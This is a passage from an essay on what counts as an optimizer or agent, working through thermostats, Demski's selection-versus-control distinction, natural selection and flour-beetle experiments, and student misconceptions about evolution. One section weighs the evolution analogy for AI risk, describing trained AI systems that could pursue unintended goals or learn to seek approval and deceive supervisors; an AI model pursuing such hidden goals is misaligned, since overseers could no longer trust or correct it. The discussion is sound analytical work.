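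Searle acknowledged that he was asserting the first point without arguing for it, and it will not persuade anyone who doubts it. He did argue for the second, and McCarthy answered him in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). McCarthy replied that belief is not everywhere, because ascribing belief to a system is useful only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about that system. This is sometimes true of thermostats. An adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child understands immediately, without learning anything about circuits. McCarthy also compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with no members or one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

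This reply shows that the ascription is useful, which Searle could accept while still calling it a metaphor. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that to have beliefs just is to be a system whose behavior one can predict reliably and extensively by taking the intentional stance. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs.

If we credit a thing with beliefs and desires whenever doing so predicts its behavior, everything may qualify. Dennett's example was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could say that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone already knew that and chose the beliefs to fit, so the description adds no predictive power. The same reply answers the claim that a brick perfectly optimizes for behaving like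 a brick.

A more serious difficulty is that an engineer who understands a thermostat completely doesn't need the strategy either. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who understand human beings as completely as engineers understand thermostats. If something is a believer only when an observer needs the strategy to predict it, people would not be believers to the Martians. Dennett answered that observers can choose whether to adopt the strategy, but how well it would work is an objective fact. The Martians could predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

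This is a better answer than Yudkowsky's requirement that there be no better description without optimization, because it lets an engineer who has all of a controller's code still ask whether the controller has goals. But the test is still how well a description predicts, so it doesn't supply Filan's mechanical definition.

Dennett then took back most of what he had granted the thermostat. The device has no concept of heat or boilers. At most it can "believe" that some unnamed thing is too F or too G, and do K in response. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states concern this room and this boiler only because someone has connected it to them.

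But suppose engineers give the thermostat an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. They also let it choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, until its states could be about practically nothing except the temperature of a room. Dennett thought there was no particular step at which real representation begins.

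Tampering with the sensor raises the question of whether the thermostat's goal concerns the room or the reading. For the simple thermostat, this question probably has no determinate answer, because nothing in the device distinguishes the two. A thermostat could instead have three sensors and act on the middle reading. If one sensor then reads 3 °C low, the room still stays near 20 °C, which is a reason to say that the goal concerns the room. If two read 3 °C low, the room no longer stays near 20 °C and the original problem returns. A device that compared its sensors with the behavior of the people in the room would be harder still to disrupt by tampering.

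### Selection and control

Demski used the thermostat to argue that the word "optimization" covers both selection and control. In selection, a process tries or evaluates many options and keeps the better ones, while in control it steers along the one path it actually takes. Demski's standard example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm modeled on the slow cooling of metal, which can also be applied to the room a thermostat controls.

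Suppose a program has to decide in advance whether the heater will be on or off at each of the next ten steps. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible schedules. The program starts with a random one, calculates the resulting temperatures from the formula, and scores the schedule by how far they stray from 20 °C. It then repeatedly changes one of the ten settings and scores the result. It keeps every improvement and sometimes keeps a change for the worse, which helps it get away from schedules that no single change would improve. It accepts changes for the worse less and less often, and finally outputs one schedule, all before the heater has done anything.

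The program can examine any schedule at any time, and a bad one wastes only the time it takes to calculate. The thermostat can't test settings this way, because each one either heats the actual room or fails to, and determines the temperature at which the next step begins.

This affects how one measures success. If the program finds the best of the 1,024 schedules, it scores 10 bits of optimization power, and the problem statement already lists the alternatives. For the thermostat, as for Demski's guided missile, someone has to decide what else could have happened. If a coin toss had set the heater at each step, the room would have averaged 17.5 °C and spent about a quarter of the time between 18.5 and 21 °C, so at any given moment the thermostat scores about 2 bits. If the owner would otherwise have watched a thermometer and worked the switch by hand, the thermostat scores almost nothing.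 If the heater would have stayed off for good, the room would eventually stay outside that range, and the formula gives an infinite score. Nothing in the thermostat determines which comparison is correct. As *Selection vs Control* points out, a controller also need not contain its objective explicitly, so an observer may have to infer the objective too.

Demski suspects that people who confuse search with control are mixing up a map with the territory. Suppose someone opens the window just after the program has chosen a schedule with the heater on for three steps in five. The schedule is still excellent for the modelled room, but the actual room cools toward 10 °C under it. The thermostat leaves the heater on and stops the fall at 13.3 °C. A search can do only as well as its model allows, while a controller's success depends on what happens in the world.

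Selection and control can also be combined. If the program read the temperature at every step, searched for a new schedule and carried out only its first setting, it would be a controller with a selection process inside. Demski considers this the best known way to build very powerful controllers, and chess programs work like this. A selection process can also involve a control problem. When evaluating an option takes a lot of effort, a search has to choose carefully what to try next, because it can't get wasted effort back.

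Demski looked for a single feature that would separate selection from control but found none satisfactory. Perfect feedback doesn't distinguish them, because a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller, and many search algorithms have only noisy estimates of how good an option is. Demski also considered whether control is distinguished by earlier choices affecting how good later ones will be. A gambler who chooses repeatedly among slot machines with fixed odds doesn't change the machines, but Demski still regards this as control because the gambler wins or loses real money on every try. The most promising candidate was that only the final output matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. But natural selection, which Demski counts as selection, never produces a final output.

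The essay ends by suggesting that selection and control may be kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object, although one kind of analysis usually suits a given object better. Selection describes what goes on inside a process, while control describes how well something performs from the outside. One can look at the annealing program from the outside, as a device that gets one chance to produce a good schedule, or at the thermostat from the inside, as if it considered "on" and "off" and chose the setting that would reduce the error. Demski admitted to remaining somewhat confused about the question.

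The doubt is fair, but the two kinds of analysis do not describe the thermostat equally faithfully. Its switch responds to a single comparison between two numbers, and no part of it evaluates what would happen under the other setting. Anyone analyzing it from the inside has to invent that evaluation, as Demski notes for controllers that lack such parts. In the annealing program, an engineer can point to the lines of code that score each schedule. The two objects therefore still differ in some way, even if "control" does not name an internal mechanism.

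### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind, draw a more general conclusion about the observer's role. They start from a standard account on which a system is an agent if it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it senses in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. The thermostat is their main illustration.

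The system's boundary has to be settled first, because moving it can change whether the other conditions are met. If the boundary encloses only the box on the wall, the system opens and closes a circuit, but the heat comes from outside it. Rosenblueth and colleagues define a thing that only controls energy outside itself as passive, so by their definitions the box can't be purposeful. If the boundary also includes the heater, the heat comes from inside, and the system looks like the source of its own actions. If it includes the room as well, the temperature is internal, and the system no longer steers anything in its surroundings. If it also includes the owner, the system sets its own goal.

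For the second condition, Abel and colleagues rely on an earlier method for identifying agents from a diagram of causes and effects. The agents it finds depend on which variables someone has put in the diagram. If a diagram of the heating system contained only the weather and the room temperature, it would leave out the thermostat, so the method could not identify it as an agent.

The difficulty with the third condition is that any behavior fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20°. A well-known result in research on inferring goals from behavior is that an objective that scores every outcome zero is consistent with anything a system does. Researchers rule out such objectives by adding a principle, such as a preference for simple goals, and Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame.

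Whether the thermostat meets the fourth condition depends on whether adapting means changing its output or changing its rule. It changes its output when the room cools, but follows one fixed rule, so it always responds to the same reading in the same way.

The argument shows that a verdict on the thermostat is incomplete until someone has said what the system is and what counts as a goal, but not that all frames are equally good. The paper calls these choices "arbitrary", which its examples don't support. The broken thermostat and the working one behave alike until someone turns the dial to 18 °C, and then only the working one responds. A frame that ignored this difference would predict the devices' behaviour less well. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame but, following Dennett, mention predictive power as a possible criterion. They describe their case as purely philosophical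 and have not yet defined frames mathematically.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025; online January 2026) rejects this approach because it would make agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. The paper also denies that thermostats are agents. It sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems turn input directly into output and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory but process their input by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule. Only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class doesn't guarantee it. The paper argues that the thermostat is in Class I because it only reacts when the temperature crosses a threshold, and the way it reacts never changes.

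Their demonstration is weak support for their verdict. The thermostat they simulate has no feedback, because a timer switches it between two settings regardless of the input. They also classify thermostats inconsistently, putting "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's name for on/off control. Class II seems right for McCarthy's version, which leaves the heat as it is when the room is near the set point. At exactly 20 °C, its heater may be on or off depending on what happened earlier, which is a simple kind of memory. The mistake doesn't overturn the verdict, because the thermostat's rule is fixed in either class.

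A more basic problem is that the line between Class II and Class III depends on what one calls the rule. A thermostat could record how far the room overshoots and learn to turn the heater off earlier. Its switching rule would change with experience, which puts it in Class III. But a second, fixed rule would determine how it learns from the record. Someone who treats the record as memory and the two rules as one will put the same device in Class II. Abel and colleagues described this choice under their fourth condition, so Kagan and colleagues still need a frame.

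*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) asks for more than a changing rule. It says an agent must have all five of these elements: perception, intent, a judgment of what matters in the situation, constraints on what it may do, and feedback. Ferreira credits Rosenblueth and colleagues with showing how a machine can pursue a target, but argues that feedback can't explain how one possible target comes to matter more than another, or settle whether it is time to act. An ordinary thermostat would fail this test even if it learned from its overshoots, because it has a single target and keeps heating the house when nobody is home.

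## Evolution and search without a mind

Unlike a thermostat, natural selection has no dial that shows a set point. It also has no sensor and no part that decides what to try next. Yet it has produced eyes, wings and brains, which look far more like a designer's work than anything a thermostat does. Demski counts it as selection rather than control, but it is hard to say what makes one variant better than another, and harder to say whether anything in the process aims at better ones.

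### How selection changes a population

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring tend to inherit the differences, and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Suppose that a few plants in a large meadow have slightly deeper roots than the rest. A deep-rooted plant leaves 1 percent more offspring on average than an ordinary one, and its offspring have deep roots too. If p is the share of plants with deep roots and s is their advantage, here 0.01, the share in the next generation is

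p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps)

The top of the fraction counts the deep-rooted offspring and the bottom counts all offspring.

If 0.1 percent of the plants have deep roots at first, 0.101 percent do a generation later, and about 0.27 percent do after 100 generations. That change is too small to notice when walking through the meadow, but the ratio of deep-rooted to ordinary plants grows by 1 percent every generation, like compound interest. For the deep-rooted share to rise from 0.1 percent to 99.9 percent, the ratio has to grow about a millionfold, which takes about 1,390 generations. With an advantage of 10 percent, it would take about 145.

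The mutations behind such variants arise regardless of what the plants need. Most do nothing useful, and chance removes most of the useful ones. The formula leaves out this chance loss because it assumes a large population in which many plants already have the variant. A new variant starts with one plant, whose seeds may all land on rock. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new variant with a small advantage s survives this stage with a probability of about 2s. A variant with a 1 percent advantage therefore disappears about 98 times in 100, a loss rate that a programmer would probably not accept in a search program.

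### What selection maximizes, if anything

Fitness is an obvious candidate for an objective function in the meadow. It is roughly the number of offspring an individual can expect to leave. If an ordinary plant has a fitness of 1, the average fitness is 1 + ps, which rises from 1 to 1.01 as deep roots spread. If average fitness always rose like this, we could describe evolution as climbing a hill, much as gradient descent goes down one.

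Average fitness doesn't always rise, because an individual's fitness can depend on what others do. Suppose each animal in a large population has a base fitness of 5. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness to provide benefits worth 3, spread evenly over everyone else. Defectors give up nothing and receive the same benefits.

| Share of cooperators | A cooperator's fitness | A defector's fitness | Average |
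|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Half | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Almost none | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A defector's fitness is always 1 higher than a cooperator's, so defectors spread. Starting from one animal in a thousand, they make up 99.9 percent of the population after a little more than 80 generations. By then, selection alone has lowered the average fitness from 7 to 5.

People sometimes cite Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" (1930) as proof that selection can't lower average fitness. According to George Price's later interpretation, the theorem covers only the change that selection causes directly while the surroundings stay the same, and the other animals are part of the surroundings. When half of the animals cooperate, one generation of selection reduces the cooperators' share to 45.8 percent. If everyone still received the same benefits, this would raise average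 fitness by about 0.04, because fewer animals would be losing fitness by cooperating. But the surroundings also get worse, because fewer animals provide benefits. This lowers average fitness by about 0.125, so it falls overall.

The outcome would differ if the benefits went mainly to other cooperators. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a costly helpful trait spreads if its cost divided by its benefit is less than r, the relatedness between helper and helped. Here the cost is a third of the benefit, so cooperation would spread among full siblings, whose relatedness is one half, but not among cousins. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, argues that r more generally measures how much of the variation in a population lies between groups, and that kinship is only one way to produce such variation.

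Selection sometimes lowers average fitness in nature. *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997) describes a gene variant in mice called the t-allele. A male with one copy would normally pass it on in half of his sperm, but he passes it on in 85 to 95 percent. A male with two copies is sterile. The variant spreads easily while it is rare, because few males inherit two copies, and it continues to spread even after sterile males are common. If mating is random, transmission is 90 percent and the variant has no other effects, it settles at 80 percent of all copies of the gene, and 64 percent of males are then sterile.

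Selection can also produce cycles. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each color goes with a different mating strategy. Aggressive orange males take females from blue males. Yellow males, which resemble females, sneak past orange males, but blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. Each color becomes common and then declines as the color that beats it spreads. Because the population eventually returns to an earlier mix of colors, no score based only on that mix could rise throughout the cycle.

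The biologist Alan Grafen also defends a maximizing description, but he applies it to individuals. In his "formal Darwinism" project, individuals act as if to maximize inclusive fitness, which includes their effects on their relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. Sinervo illustrates the idea with Haldane's remark that he would give up his life for two siblings or eight cousins. A sibling shares half of his genes on average, so saving two siblings exactly makes up for his own death. Grafen proved several links between the equations for changing gene frequencies and the mathematics of an individual choosing the best of its options. Roughly, if all individuals are doing the best they can, selection has no differences to act on and no available variant could spread. The converse is also true.

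The defectors are consistent with this view. Among cooperators, an animal that defects gets 8 instead of 7, so defecting is the best it can do, even though every animal gets 5 once they all defect. Similarly, each fishing crew may be maximizing its own catch even when the crews together empty a shared sea.

The philosopher Samir Okasha is a leading critic. One objection to Grafen's links is that they describe a population after selection has stopped changing it, without showing that selection will bring it to that state. Sometimes inheritance prevents selection from doing so. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant tend to do best. When two such people have children, on average a quarter inherit two copies and develop sickle-cell disease, and another quarter inherit none and lack the protection. Because the best combination breaks up in every generation, the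 population can never consist entirely of people who have it.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent with a goal from treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants. He finds it justifiable to treat an organism as an agent when its traits work together toward a single end. He is much more skeptical of treating selection as an agent, partly because selection has no general tendency to increase a population's fitness.

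Grafen's case is strongest in predicting what organisms do, which is how biologists use it. Goodnight credits this style of reasoning with "stunning successes", such as explaining why some species produce more of one sex than the other. Okasha's criticism matters more to whether evolution is an optimizer, because it concerns the process, and nobody has found a score that the process reliably raises in every population. The lack of such a score needn't disqualify evolution. A program that learns a game by playing against itself also has a moving target, because its opponent changes whenever it does, and most people would still say that its training optimizes.

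### Selecting for small populations

An older claim about what selection maximizes concerned groups. In 1962, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding so that their group doesn't run out of food. The idea is appealing because groups that eat everything die out, and groups of restrained breeders could then take over the empty territory. But within each group, animals that breed without restraint leave more offspring and eat the food that the others left. In most mathematical models, selection between groups was too weak to overcome this advantage.

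In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created strong selection between groups in the laboratory. He kept many separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* and counted the adults in each every 37 days. In one series he founded each new set from the populations with the fewest adults, and in another from those with the most. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, populations averaged 178 beetles in the series selected for large populations and 20 in the series selected for small ones.

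Wade also kept control populations with no selection between groups. They shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50, which he attributed to selection among individuals within each population. In the large series, selection between groups had therefore mostly prevented this decline rather than raising the populations above their starting size.

When Wade selected beetles for small populations, his criterion counted only adults, and the populations met it in whatever ways their existing variation allowed. Some of the small populations ate more of their eggs and young than the controls did, and *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* reports that later work traced the evolution of population size in these beetles to larvae eating eggs. Other small populations developed more slowly or had fewer offspring. Having fewer offspring is close to the reduced breeding that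 a follower of Wynne-Edwards would have predicted, though people who retell the experiment often say that the beetles turned to cannibalism instead. Such studies are useful for teaching because what happened differs from what people expect, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo has built a prediction exercise on an insect study.

Goodnight lists a dozen lines of laboratory work on selection between groups, in beetles, plants, rats, chickens and microbes. All of them found a significant response, larger than classical models would suggest. One likely reason is that many of those models mixed the members of all surviving groups and divided them again at random, which erases the differences between groups, while Wade kept each group's descendants together. Another likely reason is that the models treated each gene's effect as independent of the others, whereas the size of a beetle population depends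 on how its members interact.

Goodnight tested the role of interactions by keeping communities of two flour beetle species and selecting whole communities for the population size or emigration rate of one of the species. Separating the two species eliminated the differences between the selected lines. Pairing each species with an unselected strain of the other restored the differences in emigration rate but not in population size. For population size, selection had shaped how the two particular strains lived together, so examining either species alone would not have revealed what had been optimized.

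These results show little about how strong selection between groups is in nature, which remains controversial. They also leave out what makes evolution a puzzle, which is that a wild population has no objective function and no person applying one. Wade's experiment had both, because he wrote down a criterion, measured each population against it and discarded those that did worst.

### The process and its products

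A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own young out of the nest, even after the chick has grown larger than the warbler. The warbler is responding to a wide-open mouth and begging calls in its nest. This response became common because in most nests it feeds the warbler's own chicks. If warblers were aiming to have descendants, we would expect them to stop feeding the cuckoo.

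Selection therefore explains why warblers have this response, which in turn explains what a particular warbler does. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides generalized the point by describing organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness. An organism does what helped its ancestors reproduce, and it need not represent reproduction as a goal or change its behavior when that behavior stops leading to reproduction.

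Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction in their own terms. They call evolution a base optimizer, a process that searches for systems that do well on some criterion. Its criterion is approximately inclusive genetic fitness. In their view, most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and only carry out heuristics that evolution has already selected. Human brains also run searches of their own, which lets people do things that are completely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. It also lets them deliberately do badly by evolution's criterion, for example by deciding not to have children, because hardly anyone cares how common their gene variants are in the population.

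Grafen's "as if" needs careful handling. A theory that warblers act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness can predict how many eggs they lay without implying that any warbler has that goal. But the theory may fail for a bird raising a cuckoo chick, because feeding that chick doesn't help the bird reproduce as feeding its own would.

Learners of this subject probably miss the distinction between process and product more often than any other. In ordinary circumstances the two descriptions agree, because a warbler that feeds the mouths in its nest does have more descendants. Everyday language blurs them further, since "The beak is for cracking seeds" can refer to the beak's history or to what the bird is doing with it, and a speaker rarely has to choose. Experiments by Kelemen and others suggest that learners also tend to explain things by purposes when they answer quickly. They may then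 say that the organism wants to survive, or that nature wants it to survive, without noticing that these are different claims.

A teacher can separate the claims by asking why warblers have the response at all, and then what would make this warbler stop feeding the chick. A learner needs to mention earlier generations to answer the first question, and mouths, calls and nests to answer the second. A learner who answers both with reproduction has missed the distinction.

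### What students think selection does

Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, asked whether students' mistakes about evolution follow a pattern. He gave a 30-question test to 42 students at the Harvard Summer School, 29 from high schools and 13 from colleges, and to three people with doctorates in biology. The questions covered variation, inheritance, adaptation, domestication, the origin of species and extinction. Students had to answer according to Darwin's theory, whether or not they believed it.

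Shtulman expected many of them to reason as biologists often did before Darwin. On the older view, which he calls transformationism, a species has an essence that changes over time, so all its members change together and parents have offspring slightly better adapted than themselves. On Darwin's view, individuals differ by chance and some leave more offspring than others. Shtulman scored each answer +1 if it fitted Darwin's view, −1 if it fitted the older one and 0 if it was ambiguous.

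In one task, participants shaded rows of moths to show how a population darkened during the nineteenth century. In a Darwinian drawing, a few dark moths appear among pale ones and become more numerous from row to row. Only 22 percent drew something like this, while 47 percent made all the moths in a row about the same shade and darkened each row a little more than the last. Another question described woodpeckers whose beaks were too short to reach the insects they ate. When asked about the offspring's beaks, 36 percent said these would be longer than the parents' because the birds needed longer ones.

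The adaptation questions used analogies. Participants read four explanations of why a youth basketball team had won more games than in the previous season, and chose the one most like Darwin's explanation of how species adapt. The explanations were that the players had grown taller, that they had practiced harder, that they had improved just by playing another season, and that more people had tried out for the same number of places. Only the last explanation works by selection, since the team can improve without any player getting better. Forty-nine percent of participants chose it.

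The biologists each scored between 28 and 30, while the average for all 45 participants was −0.5. When Shtulman grouped people by the similarity of their answers, 19 were transformationists, while the three biologists and eight of the 42 students reasoned in Darwin's way. Instruction had not been enough for many of the others. Only nine of the 19 transformationists disagreed that they had taken a class or read a book that sufficiently explained natural selection.

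The remaining 15 had apparently learned that the fittest survive and that offspring don't inherit acquired traits, and 11 of them chose the selection analogy on at least three of the five questions that used analogies. But they did no better, statistically, than the transformationists on variation, domestication, the origin of species or extinction. Shtulman concluded that they had added two Darwinian rules to an otherwise pre-Darwinian view. A teacher who asked them only about survival would have thought they understood.

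The sample was small, and the scoring placed every answer between two theories that Shtulman had chosen in advance. Other researchers think that students have no theory and just treat need as a reason for change. The transformationists' wording supports this view, since they used phrases such as "need to" and "in order to" three times as often as the Darwinian group. Shtulman replied that the students were consistent, since 89 percent of participants gave one kind of answer on at least twice as many test sections as the other. A single rule of thumb could also produce some of that consistency. However, it is hard to see how an appeal to need would explain why only 38 percent accepted that humans share an ancestor with all nine species on a list that included bees and algae.

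A student who imagines a whole species adjusting to its surroundings is picturing something closer to a thermostat than to selection. That student and one who understands selection may both agree that evolution optimizes. To tell them apart, a teacher who uses evolution to teach optimization would have to ask what changes from one generation to the next. Shtulman points out that even the word "adaptation" can mean either that the members of a group have changed or that the group has different members.

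### Evolution as an argument about AI

Alignment researchers also use evolution as evidence about what trained AIs might pursue. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, includes a recent version of the argument. Selection favored genes that helped their bearers reproduce, but the human brains that resulted pursue many other things. For example, people like sweet food because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but they went on to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. AI companies likewise train a network to perform well but cannot specify what it will pursue. A capable AI might therefore pursue something nobody intended, and the difference might become obvious only when it had options it lacked in training.

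The argument requires only that genes spread through their effects on reproduction and that brains built by those genes came to pursue other things. It doesn't require selection to maximize anything overall, so Okasha's doubts about fitness maximization don't undermine it. Some people object that humans, at more than eight billion, have done extremely well by evolution's criterion. They have so far, but the argument is about what people pursue, and a population's success doesn't show that its members were aiming at it.

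In 2023, the researcher Quintin Pope raised a more serious objection, that the argument compares training with the wrong process. The human genome has about three billion letters, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so selection could not set each connection individually. It could shape only the genome, which influences the brain's general layout, how it learns and what it finds rewarding. Each brain then learned most of what it knows from experience. Training adjusts a network's connections directly, so it is more like a person's learning than like evolution.

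The difference affects how much control there is over the result. Selection worked through crude rewards such as food and sex, with no way to correct someone who learned the wrong lesson from them. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so it is hard to see how they could have come to value it. A company can examine what its model does, judge whether the reasons were acceptable, and reward it accordingly. The model's training data also includes a great deal of writing about what people want. If the model still generalizes badly, it may behave randomly, or oddly but harmlessly, rather than skillfully pursue a different goal.

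Defenders can reply that the new comparison also has a gap, because people don't generally come to want whatever trained them. A child whose parents reward honesty may learn to value honesty, or may learn to value approval and lie when lying wins it. Better supervision makes the second outcome less likely, but supervisors mostly judge by behavior, and Hubinger's two maze-solving networks behave identically until the mazes change. A system more capable than its supervisors would also meet situations unlike any in its training.

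The reply shows that unintended goals remain possible, but it gives no reason to think that they are as likely for AI systems as they were for us. Hubinger and colleagues claimed less for the analogy than many later writers have. They called it evocative and "to some extent, an existence proof", and wrote in a footnote that they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Humans are the one case an existence proof needs, but estimating how often training produces unintended goals takes many cases, and evolution has produced very few minds that could think about its criterion and reject it. Experiments on trained networks are a better source of evidence for that estimate.

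Using evolution both as a puzzle and as evidence for AI risk can bias how students answer the puzzle. A mentor may ask a newcomer whether evolution is an optimizer and say that competent people disagree. But if the mentor has already argued that AI is dangerous because evolution optimized for fitness and produced humans, the question no longer seems open. A newcomer who says no may appear to reject the case for AI safety, and one who finds that case persuasive has a reason to say yes that has nothing to do with how selection works. Skeptics may feel the opposite pressure and deny that evolution optimizes because they dislike the conclusion they think follows.

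The reasoning can also become circular. Someone might base their idea of optimization on evolution, use that idea to classify training as optimization too, and then treat the shared label as a reason to expect the same result. Any similarity between the two depends on details such as what each process adjusts and which behavior it can reward, and calling both "optimizers" adds no evidence of it.

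People who use an example to teach a moral also tend to leave out the details that don't fit it. The flour beetles are a small instance, since the cannibals make a better warning about careless criteria than the populations that merely had fewer offspring. A mentor can reduce these risks by discussing evolution as a puzzle before mentioning AI, and by stating the argument about AI without calling evolution an optimizer. The learner can then change their mind about whether evolution is an optimizer without having to reconsider the danger from AI.

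## Proposed definitions and what each says about the three cases

Filan's bottle cap and liver examples count against defining optimization by its results, but Filan offered no replacement. Other researchers have proposed definitions based on the algorithm a system runs, whether the system recovers from interference, or how its behavior relates to a possible goal. Few of these researchers discussed all three puzzle cases, so one has to work out most of the verdicts by applying the definitions oneself.

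### Search inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. One of their examples is TreeQN, a neural network that estimates how good each action is by looking ahead through a tree of predicted future states.

The paper explicitly excludes the bottle cap because it runs no optimization algorithm. The definition also excludes the thermostat, but the reason is less obvious because the thermostat has something close to an objective. The square-root program uses only the slope of its objective function. A natural objective for the heated room is to minimize (T − 20)², whose slope, 2(T − 20), is negative when the room is too cold and positive when it is too warm. The thermostat's switch responds to that sign. If computing a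 slope is enough to represent an objective, the thermostat nearly does so too. But it doesn't search, because it can move down the slope only by heating the actual room.

Evolution fits the definition badly because the definition requires an explicitly represented objective. Selection among variants is at least like a search, and Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an optimizer. But nothing in a meadow computes a plant's fitness the way code in a training program computes a network's score. The plant just leaves some number of offspring. If the meadow counted as physically representing the objective, because deep roots lead to more seeds there, then a valley would also represent the height of a ball, and the requirement would exclude very little.

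The inconsistency matters little, because the paper's argument about trained networks doesn't depend on how one classifies evolution. Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that a system that searches will have a coherent objective is more central, because they worry about systems that push toward a coherent but unsafe objective. Yet they write in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having a coherent objective. Skalse's learning agent, which steers its environment using only a table of past results, is a reason to doubt that search is necessary.

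### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system without referring to algorithms. In Flint's definition, it is a system that tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from any configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that keeps tending toward the same targets despite disturbances. A configuration is an arrangement of everything in the system. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on, so the definition doesn't require separating the two.

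A ball in a valley is an optimizing system. The basin is every position in the valley, and the target is the bottom. The ball still reaches the bottom if someone pushes it on the way down, but not if they turn it into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, meaning that it withstands more kinds of disturbance or larger ones. For example, the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also adds a weakness, since changing one bit of its code might disable it.

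Flint also compares systems by their duality and retargetability. Duality is the extent to which a system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. The system of robot and ball divides easily into the two. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while it remains an optimizing system. Reversing a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, but no microscopic change would make a ball rolling without the robot go somewhere else.

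A tree in a sealed box of soil and air is also an optimizing system. It grows to full size from a seed or a sapling, and often even after someone cuts it off at the base. It doesn't divide into two parts, and it is only moderately retargetable, since giving it leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once. According to Flint, natural selection explains how trees came to exist but isn't what makes this one grow, so it isn't the part that optimizes here.

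A satellite is not an optimizing system, because if something nudges it, it stays in the new orbit instead of returning to the old one. Flint's essay later contradicts this by listing a satellite as a system that loops through its target configurations, but the first verdict is right if the satellite has no engine. A commenter pointed out that the verdict also depends on the target. Thin air slows low satellites until they fall, so they do tend toward becoming wreckage on the ground. If that is the target, firing an engine to stay in orbit is a disturbance, but if the target is the orbit and the engine is part of the system, the air is the disturbance.

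Flint excludes the bottle cap for two connected reasons. The configurations with all the water inside the bottle are both the basin and the target, so the target is no smaller than the basin. And if someone moves a molecule outside, nothing brings it back. The commenter objected that the first reason depends on the choice of basin, which could equally be water anywhere in the room. The second reason still holds under that definition. The commenter imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, every molecule would eventually hit this cap and end up in the bottle, which would make the bottle an optimizing system. No passive material could do this, but the example shows that a bottle with an ordinary cap isn't an optimizing system because nothing brings outside molecules back.

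The heated room easily meets this definition. The simulated room settles between 18.5 and 21 °C from any ordinary starting temperature and returns to that range after a draft, though the heater can't compensate for an open window. The room is also retargetable, since someone can turn the dial. Another commenter observed that such a system is easier to retarget through its sensor than through its heater. Tampering with the sensor changes the temperature at which the room settles, while damaging the heater just leaves the room cold.

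Evolution meets the definition in many populations. In the meadow, deep-rooted plants take over from almost any starting mix, and do so again if someone replants some ordinary plants. The population of animals that cooperate or defect also meets it, but its target is a population of defectors with a lower average fitness. The definition doesn't require a score that selection raises everywhere, so it avoids the dispute over fitness maximization. The definition is harder to apply to the whole history of life. Flint calls life on Earth an optimizing system, which leaves open what its target is. The first commenter's colleague suggested any state in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. That covers an enormous variety of worlds, and the fossil record, with its mass extinctions and new groups of organisms, makes it doubtful that life tends toward stability.

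### What Flint's definition lets in and leaves out

Some programs optimize without improving a guess. For example, a program could minimize (x² − 2)² by setting the slope, 4x(x² − 2), to zero and solving with algebra. The solutions are 0, √2 and −√2. The objective function is 4 at x = 0 and 0 at the other two, so the program returns √2 or −√2. It solves the same problem as gradient descent, but it has no current guess that could be disturbed and then recover.

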